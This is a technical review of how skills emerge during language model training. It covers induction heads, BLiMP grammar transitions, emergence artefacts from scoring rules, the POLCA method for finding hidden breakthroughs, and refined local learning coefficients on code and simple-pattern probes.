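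However, a large drop doesn't prove that the model is matching pairs. The model may only have learned that tokens already in the text are likely to appear again. If it spread its probability evenly over the 50 tokens of the first copy, its loss on the second would be log 50 = 3.9 nats and its score −6.9. This is a realistic stage of learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Edelman and colleagues in which models first predicted from how often each symbol had appeared in the text, and only later from pairs. Shuffling the second copy controls for this, because it keeps the tokens but removes the repeated pairs.

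Many studies measure attention instead of loss. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token's earlier occurrence. Saldaña Ulloa found a score of 0.98 for the best head in the finished Pythia-160M, where a random head would score about 0.01. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) averages over 100 strings of 8 to 20 tokens, while *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses 1,000 random sequences.

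Attention scores also don't always match behaviour. In one experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a penalty during training lowered the prefix-matching score, but some models still learned to continue repeated random sequences. One of them got the information from neighbouring positions. A flat attention score is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot copy, unless its loss on the second copy is also flat.

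### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues used the prefix-matching score to find what determines when this transition happens. For most runs, they trained a two-layer transformer with 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text and saved 30 checkpoints. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 texts and the context size, the number of tokens in each text, from 4 to 2,048. They fitted connected straight lines to each score curve and took the first bend as the start of the transition.

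The number of training steps before that bend closely followed

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where *B* is the batch size and *C* the context size. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed timings, in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Since the timings span a wide range, this still leaves room for sizeable errors in individual cases. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed at all.

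Pythia trains on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula predicts that its transition starts at about step 390, after 0.8 billion tokens. The token counts of Olsson and colleagues, who trained different models, imply a later window of steps 1,200 to 2,400. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) also found that in-context learning in Pythia improved most between 1 and 2 billion tokens (roughly steps 500 to 1,000). Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so it is unclear how abrupt the improvement was.

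With longer contexts, the transition came after fewer training steps, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that longer texts delayed it in their simplified task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that context size has opposing effects. A longer text makes the earlier pair harder to find, but in natural language it also provides more tokens per training step and more repeated pairs. When they changed only the share of training texts containing repeated pairs, more repetition made the score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began.

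### Specialised heads and human reading times

Learning grammar may also involve a sudden change in attention heads. Early evidence came from BERT, a masked language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Aoyama and Wilcox report that Chen and colleagues, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), found that heads linking grammatically related words emerged suddenly in BERT and that BLiMP accuracy jumped soon afterwards. But across 25 runs from different random starting weights, the strength of these attention patterns had no significant correlation with BLiMP accuracy.

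Aoyama and Wilcox looked for the same transition in three Pythia models and in small versions of GPT-2 that they trained themselves. For each type of grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its subject, they found the attention head whose strongest links matched it most often. In Pythia, the overall match rose suddenly at about 512 million tokens, near step 256, and BLiMP accuracy increased right after. The checkpoints are far apart, so the order of these events is only approximate.

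Aoyama and Wilcox then compared the models with human readers. A word's surprisal is the model's loss on it, and people tend to read surprising words more slowly. The researchers predicted reading times in four datasets from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding a model's surprisal improved the predictions. The improvement grew early in training but later shrank, even though the model's loss continued to fall.

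Earlier work had placed this peak at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox changed the batch size of their GPT-2 models, which moved the transition in attention heads, and the peak moved with it. The peak and the transition coincided in three of the four datasets, but not in MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors. A model without attention layers showed no decline.

The evidence that the heads cause the decline is weaker. When heads were removed one at a time from Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, a head's induction score had a correlation of 0.7 with the resulting gain in fit on one dataset. But this was one of about 200 correlations, none of which remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the correlations tended to have opposite signs in Pythia and GPT-2. Aoyama and Wilcox also penalised the attention patterns during training. Suppressing the grammatical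 pattern generally improved the fit to reading times at the end of training, while suppressing copying had mixed effects. The fit of many models still declined somewhat, so the transition probably contributes to the loss of fit but doesn't explain all of it.

### Skills outside the test

A diagnostic set can only reveal a skill that its designer thought to include. The review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) concludes that BLiMP has limited coverage of syntax even for English. BLiMP also generates its sentences from templates, which *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises for producing little structural variety. A model may also fail an item because it doesn't know a word in it. Zorro, a similar test described in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), avoids this by using only words common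 in speech to children.

Random tokens have a similar limitation: they are a poor test for heads that copy concepts, because a string of random tokens has no coherent meaning to copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes these heads from heads that copy tokens, and follows both through the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and another open model, OLMo-2-7B. Function-vector heads, another group, are a separate possible explanation of in-context learning.

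Adding more diagnostics covers more skills, but only skills someone has already named. A researcher who finds nothing on BLiMP should also track a statistic that requires no named skill, such as the LLC or the loss on ordinary text, or sort validation examples by how their losses change. Sorting the examples this way can expose skills nobody had named.

### Averages over sub-tests

If accuracy on one BLiMP paradigm jumps from 50% to 100% while the other 66 stay the same, the overall score rises by only 0.75 points, which is less than the uncertainty in Saldaña Ulloa's estimates. A fall on another paradigm could cancel that rise.

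Large differences of this kind are common. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 billion tokens averaged 80% but scored only 23% on one paradigm, which tests a rule against sentences like "There is each book on the table". A score that far below 50% means that the model consistently prefers the wrong sentence. A comparable model trained on 100 million tokens averaged 75% and also scored 23% on this paradigm. On another paradigm, the model trained on 100 million tokens scored 21% and the one trained on 10 billion scored 58%.

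Accuracy on a third paradigm, which tests reflexive pronouns such as "herself", rose early in training and then fell. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) suggests that such declines may come either from a model applying a rule too broadly or from biases in BLiMP. When Renduchintala and Bhatia added a small amount of synthetic text with about 30 examples of the construction to the training data, final accuracy rose from 37% to 72%. With about 3,000 examples, it reached 79%. Gains of 12 to 18 points on five other paradigms are less convincing, because adding unrelated synthetic text changed some scores by up to 11 points.

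Plotting every paradigm separately is the obvious safeguard, but it requires enough pairs. A sample of 2,000 pairs leaves about 30 per paradigm, with an uncertainty of roughly ±18 percentage points. Using all 1,000 pairs in each paradigm reduces this to about ±3. With 67 curves, some will also jump by chance. Researchers can check whether a jump recurs in the extra Pythia seeds released by van der Wal and colleagues.

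### Jumps created by the scoring rule

A test can show a sudden jump even when the model improves smoothly. This objection comes from a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such abilities are a product of the scoring rule. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that discontinuous or nonlinear scores produce apparent jumps, while continuous or linear scores show smooth, predictable progress.

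Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. This is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% when *p* is 0.8, and 60% when *p* is 0.95. A graph of the share of correct answers would therefore stay near zero and then climb steeply, even if *p* rose steadily.

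BLiMP also has a threshold, since a pair counts as correct when its margin is above zero. If the margins in one paradigm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, accuracy rises from 7% to 93% as the average margin rises from −0.3 to +0.3. Plotting the average margin alongside accuracy would show whether the model itself changed quickly.

Several replies argue that some jumps remain when the score is continuous. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, found that performance on certain tasks began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold, whichever type of score they used. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs with different random seeds. On some tasks the runs fall into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that did not, and the groups can remain distinct when the score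 is a continuous loss. Averaging over runs would hide this split. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) argues instead that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve a certain retrieval task. That explains a jump between model sizes, but it doesn't settle whether a model with enough layers learns the task suddenly.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) judge emergence by looking for an internal mechanism that explains the ability and asking whether intervening on it changes the model's behaviour. They regard an abrupt curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

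Both kinds of evidence support a sudden change in induction. Aoyama and colleagues scored one model on repeated random sequences using four measures: attention, the best head's direct contribution to the right prediction, the average rank of the right token, and accuracy, or how often that token ranked first. All four changed abruptly at around the same time. Accuracy rose slightly later, as expected, because a token that moves from last place to second still counts as wrong. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a synthetic task dropped suddenly to near zero as induction heads formed. The evidence for a sudden change in grammar is weaker. Saldaña Ulloa reports accuracies for BLiMP but no margins, so a gradual change in Pythia's preferences could still explain the steep rise in accuracy after step 128.

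## Splitting one validation set example by example to find hidden breakthroughs

Researchers can also search for transitions without naming a skill in advance. They can record a separate loss curve for every token, as Chang and colleagues did, and then group the tokens whose curves change at the same time. If the tokens in a group share a feature, such as following a comma, that feature suggests what the model has learned. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called POLCA, which also splits each token's loss curve into parts because one token may depend on several skills.

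### Smooth averages of sharp drops

Suppose a validation set consists of four equal groups of tokens. The loss on each group falls from 5 nats to 1 between two consecutive checkpoints, but at a different time for each group:

| Checkpoint | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
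| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each group's loss drops suddenly, but the average falls in a straight line. With 400 groups, each drop would lower the average by only 0.01 nats. If the groups differ in size and the largest improve first, the average falls quickly and then more slowly, like a typical loss curve.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, produced this effect with 64 small tasks, each of which was to determine whether two particular bits in a random string differ. The loss on each task dropped sharply, usually earlier for the more frequent tasks, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop for a single task.

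There is similar evidence from ordinary text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each validation token:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the time of the drop for token *i*, $\Delta_i$ is its size, $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss afterwards. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real average loss. On average, the drop came earliest for tokens from books, papers and general web pages, and latest for code. A probe set of code would therefore tend to show transitions later in training than one of books.

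The formula allows only one drop per token, so the fit captures the largest drop and leaves out smaller ones. It can also describe a gradual decline, using a low $\lambda_i$. The close match therefore doesn't prove that every token has one sharp drop.

### Single-skill and multi-skill tokens

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's abilities consist of indivisible skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A single-skill token depends on one of them, so its loss drops once. A multi-skill token depends on several, so its loss can drop in stages. (They call these tokens monogenic and polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many.)

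Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes, which suggests that predicting most tokens takes several skills. This evidence comes from finished models rather than checkpoints, and because each size was trained only once, some of the sharp changes may be noise. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that learning could be smooth, with no discrete skills behind it.

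Minniti and colleagues constructed a case that requires two skills. The model must compute two values, each 0 or 1. The correct answer is 0 if both values are 1, and 1 otherwise. One value is specific to the task, while all 32 tasks share the other. A model that can compute only the task's own value can determine the answer when that value is 0, which is half the time. In the other half, the two answers are equally likely, so its loss is 1 bit (0.69 nats). Its average loss should therefore be half a bit. The measured loss paused near this level, then dropped again when the model learned the shared value.

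Clustering whole loss curves works poorly for tokens that depend on several skills, because the largest drop dominates the comparison. For example, suppose a model is learning to add. Its loss falls by 2 nats on hundreds digits at step 500 and by 2 nats on tens digits at step 900. At step 2,000 it learns to carry, which lowers the loss by another 0.2 nats on the hundreds and tens digits that need a carry. A clustering algorithm would probably separate hundreds digits from tens digits but leave the digits that need a carry mixed with the others.

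### How POLCA works

POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) separates the effects of different skills based on how the weights move. A direction in weight space is a fixed combination of changes to the weights, such as raising one weight while lowering another by twice as much. If the model acquires a skill by moving along one direction, the loss change from that movement should reflect that skill alone.

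The method begins by choosing directions in which the loss is highly curved, meaning that its slope changes quickly as the weights move. At regular intervals during training, Kangaslahti and colleagues compute the direction of highest curvature at right angles to those already chosen. This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, after they remove the earlier directions. They estimate the Hessian from a sample of training examples. Some high-curvature directions only reflect weights swinging back and forth, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average loss rises over training.

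They then attribute each token's loss change to movement along the remaining directions. For a token *x* and two consecutive checkpoints with weights $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$, the first-order formula is

$$\ell(x;w_{t+1})-\ell(x;w_t)\approx\sum_{b}\langle b,\nabla\ell(x;w_t)\rangle\,\langle b,w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$$

The sum runs over the directions *b*, each of length 1. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is the distance the weights moved along *b*. If a token's loss has a slope of −0.5 along one direction and the weights move by 0.2, that direction contributes −0.10 nats. Another direction with a slope of 0.3 and a movement of 0.1 contributes +0.03 nats. Together they predict that the token's loss falls by 0.07 nats, a total that hides the two opposing changes. The weights move by the same amount for every token, so tokens respond differently only because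 their slopes differ. The full method adds a correction for curvature, which changes the results only slightly.

The running total of these contributions gives a projected loss curve for each token along each direction. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues remove the tokens whose projected loss rises and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, which groups similar curves and sets outliers aside. Because they cluster each direction separately, a token that requires several skills can belong to one group for its digit position and another for carrying.

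### Finding carries in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. The probe set was 1,250 held-out sums, each with four answer digits, for a total of 5,000 output tokens. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, the tens digit needs a carry because 7 + 6 is more than 9, while the hundreds digit does not. They computed 50 directions, one every 200 steps, from a sample of 1,250 training examples.

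Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. The highest purity, meaning the share of a cluster's tokens that need a carry, was 0.514. This is little better than chance, since 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need a carry when the digits are random. The best POLCA cluster had a purity of 0.973 and included 74% of the relevant carry tokens, not counting outliers. These figures exclude clusters made up mainly of thousands digits, where a carry means the digit is 1.

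The other measure is the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough, a change that comes after the average loss has levelled off, here at step 1,000. For each curve *f*, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the step *t* that maximises

$$[f(t+100)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-100)]$$

A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if this step comes after step 1,000 on average. The table compares several versions of the method. Loss Change Allocation (LCA) is an earlier technique that follows individual weights instead of directions.

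| Curves clustered | Highest purity for carrying | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in plain loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| LCA with 50 weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

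The purity comparison is somewhat tilted towards POLCA, because its score is the highest over up to 50 clusterings, while plain loss has only one. This can't explain the whole difference, since LCA also used 50 sets of curves and reached only 0.792. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the type of direction and the clustering settings that worked best on this task, so POLCA's purity would probably be lower on a new one.

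Random directions reach a purity of 0.902, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from splitting the loss by direction, whether or not the directions have high curvature. High curvature matters much more for finding hidden breakthroughs, whose share falls from 0.355 with high-curvature directions to 0.031 with random ones.

That share is harder to interpret than purity. Every curve, even a gently bending one, has a step where the expression is largest, so the test measures how late the main change comes rather than how sharp it is. About nine in ten of the high-curvature directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may also favour late changes. The share of 0 for plain loss is based on only two clusters. A stronger test would also require a minimum size and speed for each change.

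### Grammar in Wikipedia text

For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They used 12,600 validation tokens as the probe set and analysed checkpoints every 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss rose.

Clustering the plain loss found only two groups, neither of them surprising. One consisted of padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length, and the other of tokens that continue a noun, such as the later parts of a long name. The POLCA clusters were more varied. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled them with descriptions such as:

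- a comma after a parenthetical phrase, as in "in Leagrave, in Luton,"
- the word "of"
- punctuation after a noun phrase
- the start or continuation of a foreign proper noun
- a repeated line break.

Along one direction, when the projected loss fell for one of two clusters, it tended to rise for the other, though the falls were generally larger. One cluster contained appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them, as in "A diaeresis, a type of diacritic". The other contained similar phrases that follow a comma but don't rename anything, such as items in a list.

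Some of the projected curves changed suddenly while the plain loss on the same tokens was smooth, but the changes were small. In the two directions the paper presents in most detail, the projected loss moved by roughly 0.5 and 0.1 nats, while the plain loss began near 10 nats. A change of this size could reflect a real but minor skill, or one part of a broader gradual improvement.

The labels are also less certain than in the addition task, where the right answers are known. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and the three before it. A cluster received a simple label if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of the tokens at one of these positions. At least one cluster met this condition in 22 of the 26 remaining directions. It is hard to tell how impressive this is without knowing how many random groups of tokens would also qualify.

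The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster. This leaves room for judgement. For example, the paper's text describes one cluster as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, but its figure labels the same cluster "from" and "the". Scoring the labels on tokens not used to choose them would be a useful check.

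### How the choice of text and checkpoints limits POLCA

In POLCA, the validation tokens determine which loss curves are available to cluster, and a sample of training examples determines the directions. This sample contained 1,000 examples for the Wikipedia model. A skill that few of these examples require adds little to the average curvature, so its direction may never be selected, even if many validation tokens depend on it. Repeating the analysis with directions from a different sample would show which clusters are stable.

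The filtering removes further evidence. In the Wikipedia run, it dropped an average of 6,656 of the 12,600 tokens, or 53%, from each direction because their projected loss rose. A token dropped from one direction can remain in another, but the method can easily miss a change that makes many tokens harder to predict. The smallest permitted cluster was 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the probe set, so a rarer skill could not form its own cluster.

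High-curvature directions may not be the best choice. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly within a few high-curvature directions, which change slowly during training. But *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training stopped reducing the loss when updates could move only along such directions, and continued normally when updates avoided them. Kangaslahti and colleagues use a broader set of directions, accumulated over the whole of training, and omit those that don't reduce the loss. They still regard the best choice of directions as an open question, and note that a single direction could combine several concepts.

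Both of the paper's models are very small by current standards, and the Hessian calculations would need much more compute for larger ones. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, because its formula assumes that the slope of a token's loss stays roughly constant between them. That is plausible over 20 steps but much less so over the 1,000 steps between most public Pythia checkpoints. Anyone repeating the experiments would also need to resolve some inconsistencies in the published settings. The paper gives the interval for the addition task as 20 steps in one place and 5 in another. For the Wikipedia model, it describes 30 directions computed 750 steps apart, which would not fit into the model's 14,000 steps of training.

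A clear cluster doesn't establish that the model learned one new skill. Minniti and colleagues point out that a transition on a group of examples could reflect one reusable computation or several that the model learned partly or together. Researchers could test this by reversing the weight movement along the relevant direction and checking whether the model's predictions get worse only on the tokens in the cluster. They could also retrain with another random seed and check whether the same tokens cluster together, much as Chang and colleagues did for individual loss curves.

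POLCA may also miss learning that has not yet affected the loss. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), Naidu, Wang and colleagues found that models learned intermediate steps of a computation before their loss on the task began to fall. Disabling individual features that represented these steps hurt performance, so the models relied on them. Detecting such features when they first form requires measuring the model's internal activity as well as its loss.

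## Learning coefficients restricted to code and to simple text patterns

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can reveal changes in a model that barely affect its loss, but researchers can't tell from a single value for the whole model and all its training text which part of the model changed or which patterns in the text were involved. Wang and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2025) therefore restricted the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC measures one component, such as an attention head, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the loss on the pretraining mixture. Researchers can also combine the two restrictions.

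### Refining the definition and the estimate

To combine them, split the checkpoint's weights into $v^*$, the weights of the chosen head, and $u^*$, all the others. Let ℓ′ be the loss on the chosen text. V(ε) is now the volume of settings of *v* near $v^*$ for which the loss ℓ′($u^*$, *v*) stays within ε of its value at the checkpoint. The refined LLC is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

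As with the ordinary LLC, λ counts extra bits, but now only for this head's weights and only for accuracy on this text.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is $a^2$ on prose and $b^2$ on code. On an equal mixture of the two, both weights affect the loss and the LLC is 1. On code alone, the LLC is 1/2. The LLC of *a* alone, measured on code, is 0.

The estimate changes in the same way:

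$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,\ell'_n(u^*,v)-\ell'_n(u^*,v^*)\right)$$

SGLD updates only the head's weights, using gradients computed on the new text, and the researcher then averages the loss on that same text. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 samples each, with *nβ* = 30 and γ = 200.

In theory, rare text counts as much as common text. If code makes up 1% of the mixture, it contributes $b^2/100$ to the loss, and *b* still adds 1/2 to the LLC because steepness doesn't matter. In practice it matters a great deal. For a loss of $cb^2$, the estimate averages

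$$\frac{n\beta c}{2n\beta c+\gamma}$$

With Wang and colleagues' settings, this is 0.115 when *c* is 1 and 0.0015 when *c* is 0.01. Both are below the exact value of 0.5 because γ keeps the weight close to the checkpoint. A pattern that is rare in the mixture therefore contributes almost nothing to the estimate, but it contributes much more when the probe set is one in which it is common.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) split the distribution of real text into patterns of different strengths and proved that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates are insensitive to the weakest ones. The strength of a pair of tokens is the square root of its probability. Raising β makes the estimate sensitive to rarer pairs.

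### Code and the two induction heads

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer transformer whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. They label its 16 attention heads by layer and position, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Eleven others are multigram heads, which mainly help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

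For the first probe set, Wang and colleagues used code from GitHub. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected the induction heads to have higher LLCs on it than on the pretraining mixture. They expected lower LLCs for heads that had learned multigrams uncommon in code. Both predictions held. More interestingly, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the pretraining mixture at the end of training, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC than head 1:7 on code.

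This suggests that head 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. To test the idea, the researchers ablated each head in turn by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. For each head, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most across 100,000 samples of training text. For 1:6, these tokens more often completed repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. The test doesn't rely on SGLD, so it provides independent support. However, the researchers compared the heads by reading examples and did not count how many tokens of each kind depend on each head.

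The two heads' curves on code also differed in timing, with 1:6 bending and peaking several thousand steps later than 1:7. Wang and colleagues checked this timing with the in-context learning score. When they ablated 1:7, the score improved at about the time that the code curve for 1:6 peaked. When they ablated 1:6 instead, the improvement matched the peak for 1:7. The apparent single transition in the model's overall in-context learning therefore seems to contain two, one for each head.

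Most changes of text had much less effect. Wang and colleagues also computed the LLC of the whole model on a range of other datasets:

| Probe text | Curve compared with the original LLC curve |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Similar shape; the drop in stage LM3 comes slightly earlier |
| Short, simple stories | Similar shape; the drop in LM3 flattens out |
| Text in various human languages | Similar shape; the drop in LM3 flattens out |
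| Abstracts of scientific papers | Similar shape; the drop is more pronounced and lasts into LM4 |
| Code | Different shape; the development of induction stands out |

Wang and colleagues used a slightly higher *nβ* than in the original stage analysis, and they think this is a more likely cause of the small shifts in the drop than the text is. Anyone comparing probe sets should therefore keep the sampling settings the same.

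The choice of statistic also matters. Wang and colleagues repeated the code measurement with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. On the pretraining mixture, this statistic showed some of the same stages as the LLC. On code, it was noisy, did not reflect most stage boundaries and gave no clear additional information about the heads. Wang and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

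Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different random seeds. Of the four models, two developed a pair of induction heads and two developed only one. The specialisation of 1:6 is therefore a finding about one model and can't be a general feature of this architecture.

### Patterns that a one-layer model can predict

The second probe tests for simple patterns. A one-layer transformer can learn which token tends to follow another and some sequences with gaps, but it can't form induction heads. Wang and colleagues trained such a model and used it in place of the true data distribution. If the two-layer model has learned some of these simple patterns, its LLC on this distribution should reflect them and leave out more complex skills.

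The one-layer model doesn't write new text for the probe, which would be slow. Instead, both models read the same text, and the loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

$$D=\sum_t M(t)\log\frac{M(t)}{p_w(t)}$$

Here *M*(*t*) is the one-layer model's probability for token *t*, and $p_w(t)$ is the two-layer model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

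Better predictions can increase this loss. Suppose a token completes a repeated pair, and the one-layer model gives it a probability of 0.1, while the two-layer model, which has learned induction, gives it 0.9. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.1 log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76 nats. Before it learned induction, the two-layer model might also have given the token a probability of 0.1, which would make the divergence zero.

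Early in training, the heads' LLCs on this probe were similar to those on the full pretraining data. They began to diverge around LM3, the stage in which previous-token heads form. On the one-layer probe, the LLCs of first-layer multigram heads began to fall, while those of second-layer heads kept rising until LM5. Some of the decline was easy to explain, because several heads had helped with simple sequences early on and later became previous-token or induction heads. The decline in the first-layer multigram heads was more surprising, since ablation suggested that they mainly helped to predict multigrams throughout training.

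Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were ceasing to handle some simple sequences and starting to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. Individual examples fit this account. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 only completed words such as "Santiago". Head 0:7 at first helped to complete words such as "transactions" and "transformation", but later became important for closing brackets.

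The stages were less regular in these experiments than in the original analysis. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, the LLC of the whole model never fell, so there was no LM3. The values for the multigram heads still began to decline after LM2 in every run, so measuring the heads separately showed a change that did not always appear in the whole-model curve.

### Testing the multigram circuit with brackets

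Closing brackets test more directly whether the two layers work together. The model only has to track that a bracket is open in "(see page 3)", but it must also track the order in "(see [3])", because the square bracket has to close before the round one. Head 1:5 specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks. An automatic check classified 98% of the tokens most affected by its removal as patterns of this kind.

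On artificial sentences containing parentheses, ablating 1:5 sharply increased the loss. To find out whether 1:5 needed the first layer's multigram heads, Wang and colleagues used a technique called path patching:

1. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated and saved the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the intact model again, but replaced the output of 1:5 with the saved one.
3. They compared the resulting loss with the normal loss.

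In the second run every other head works normally, so any increase in loss must come from the information that 1:5 did not receive. On nested brackets, withholding this information began to raise the loss at about the time the LLC curves suggested the first-layer heads were changing roles. On unnested brackets, it raised the loss during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of LM5. The first layer's input to 1:5 therefore seems to remain important mainly for nested brackets.

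Wang and colleagues call this cooperation between the layers the multigram circuit. They also measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from the part of the model's internal state that each first-layer head writes to. These scores began to rise together for the multigram heads during LM4, as expected if the heads form a shared circuit. But the bracket test covers only artificial sentences and one second-layer head, so it doesn't establish that the circuit handles complex multigrams in general. Hoogland said in *38.2*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), that the team still did not fully understand the model.

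The researchers used the LLC to decide where to look, but most of the evidence that the circuit exists comes from the ablations, path patching and reading scores.

### When the checkpoint is not at a minimum

The definition of the LLC assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is seldom true even on the pretraining mixture. A probe dataset that differs from the mixture adds a second problem, because training never minimised the loss on that data alone. The model could often improve on code, for example, by getting worse at prose.

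A head with one weight is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the checkpoint be at *v* = 0, the best value for the pretraining mixture, and let the loss on code be $(v-d)^2$. The best value for code is then *d*. SGLD moves the weight some way towards *d*, which lowers the loss, and also spreads it out at random, which raises the loss. With exact sampling, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\frac{1}{2n\beta+\gamma}-d^2\left(1-\frac{\gamma^2}{(2n\beta+\gamma)^2}\right)\right]$$

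The first term in the brackets comes from the random spread and the second from the movement towards *d*. With *nβ* = 30 and γ = 200, the results are:

| Distance *d* from the best value for code | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 |
| 0.05 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | −0.007 |
| 1 | −12.1 |

At a distance of 1, for instance, the loss at the checkpoint is 1 but the sampled weights have an average loss of only 0.596, so the estimate is 30 × (0.596 − 1) = −12.1. An LLC can't be negative, so this value doesn't measure complexity. Strengthening the pull towards the checkpoint by raising γ tenfold brings the estimate closer to zero, at −1.7, but it is still negative.

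The small positive value at a distance of 0.05 is more worrying in practice, because nothing about it looks wrong. A real head has thousands of weights, and the loss may rise in most directions and fall in only a few, so the total can be positive but too low. This could also explain the gap between the induction heads on code, since head 1:7 might have had more room to improve there, which would have lowered its estimate. Checking whether the average code loss falls along the SGLD chains for either head would help to rule this out.

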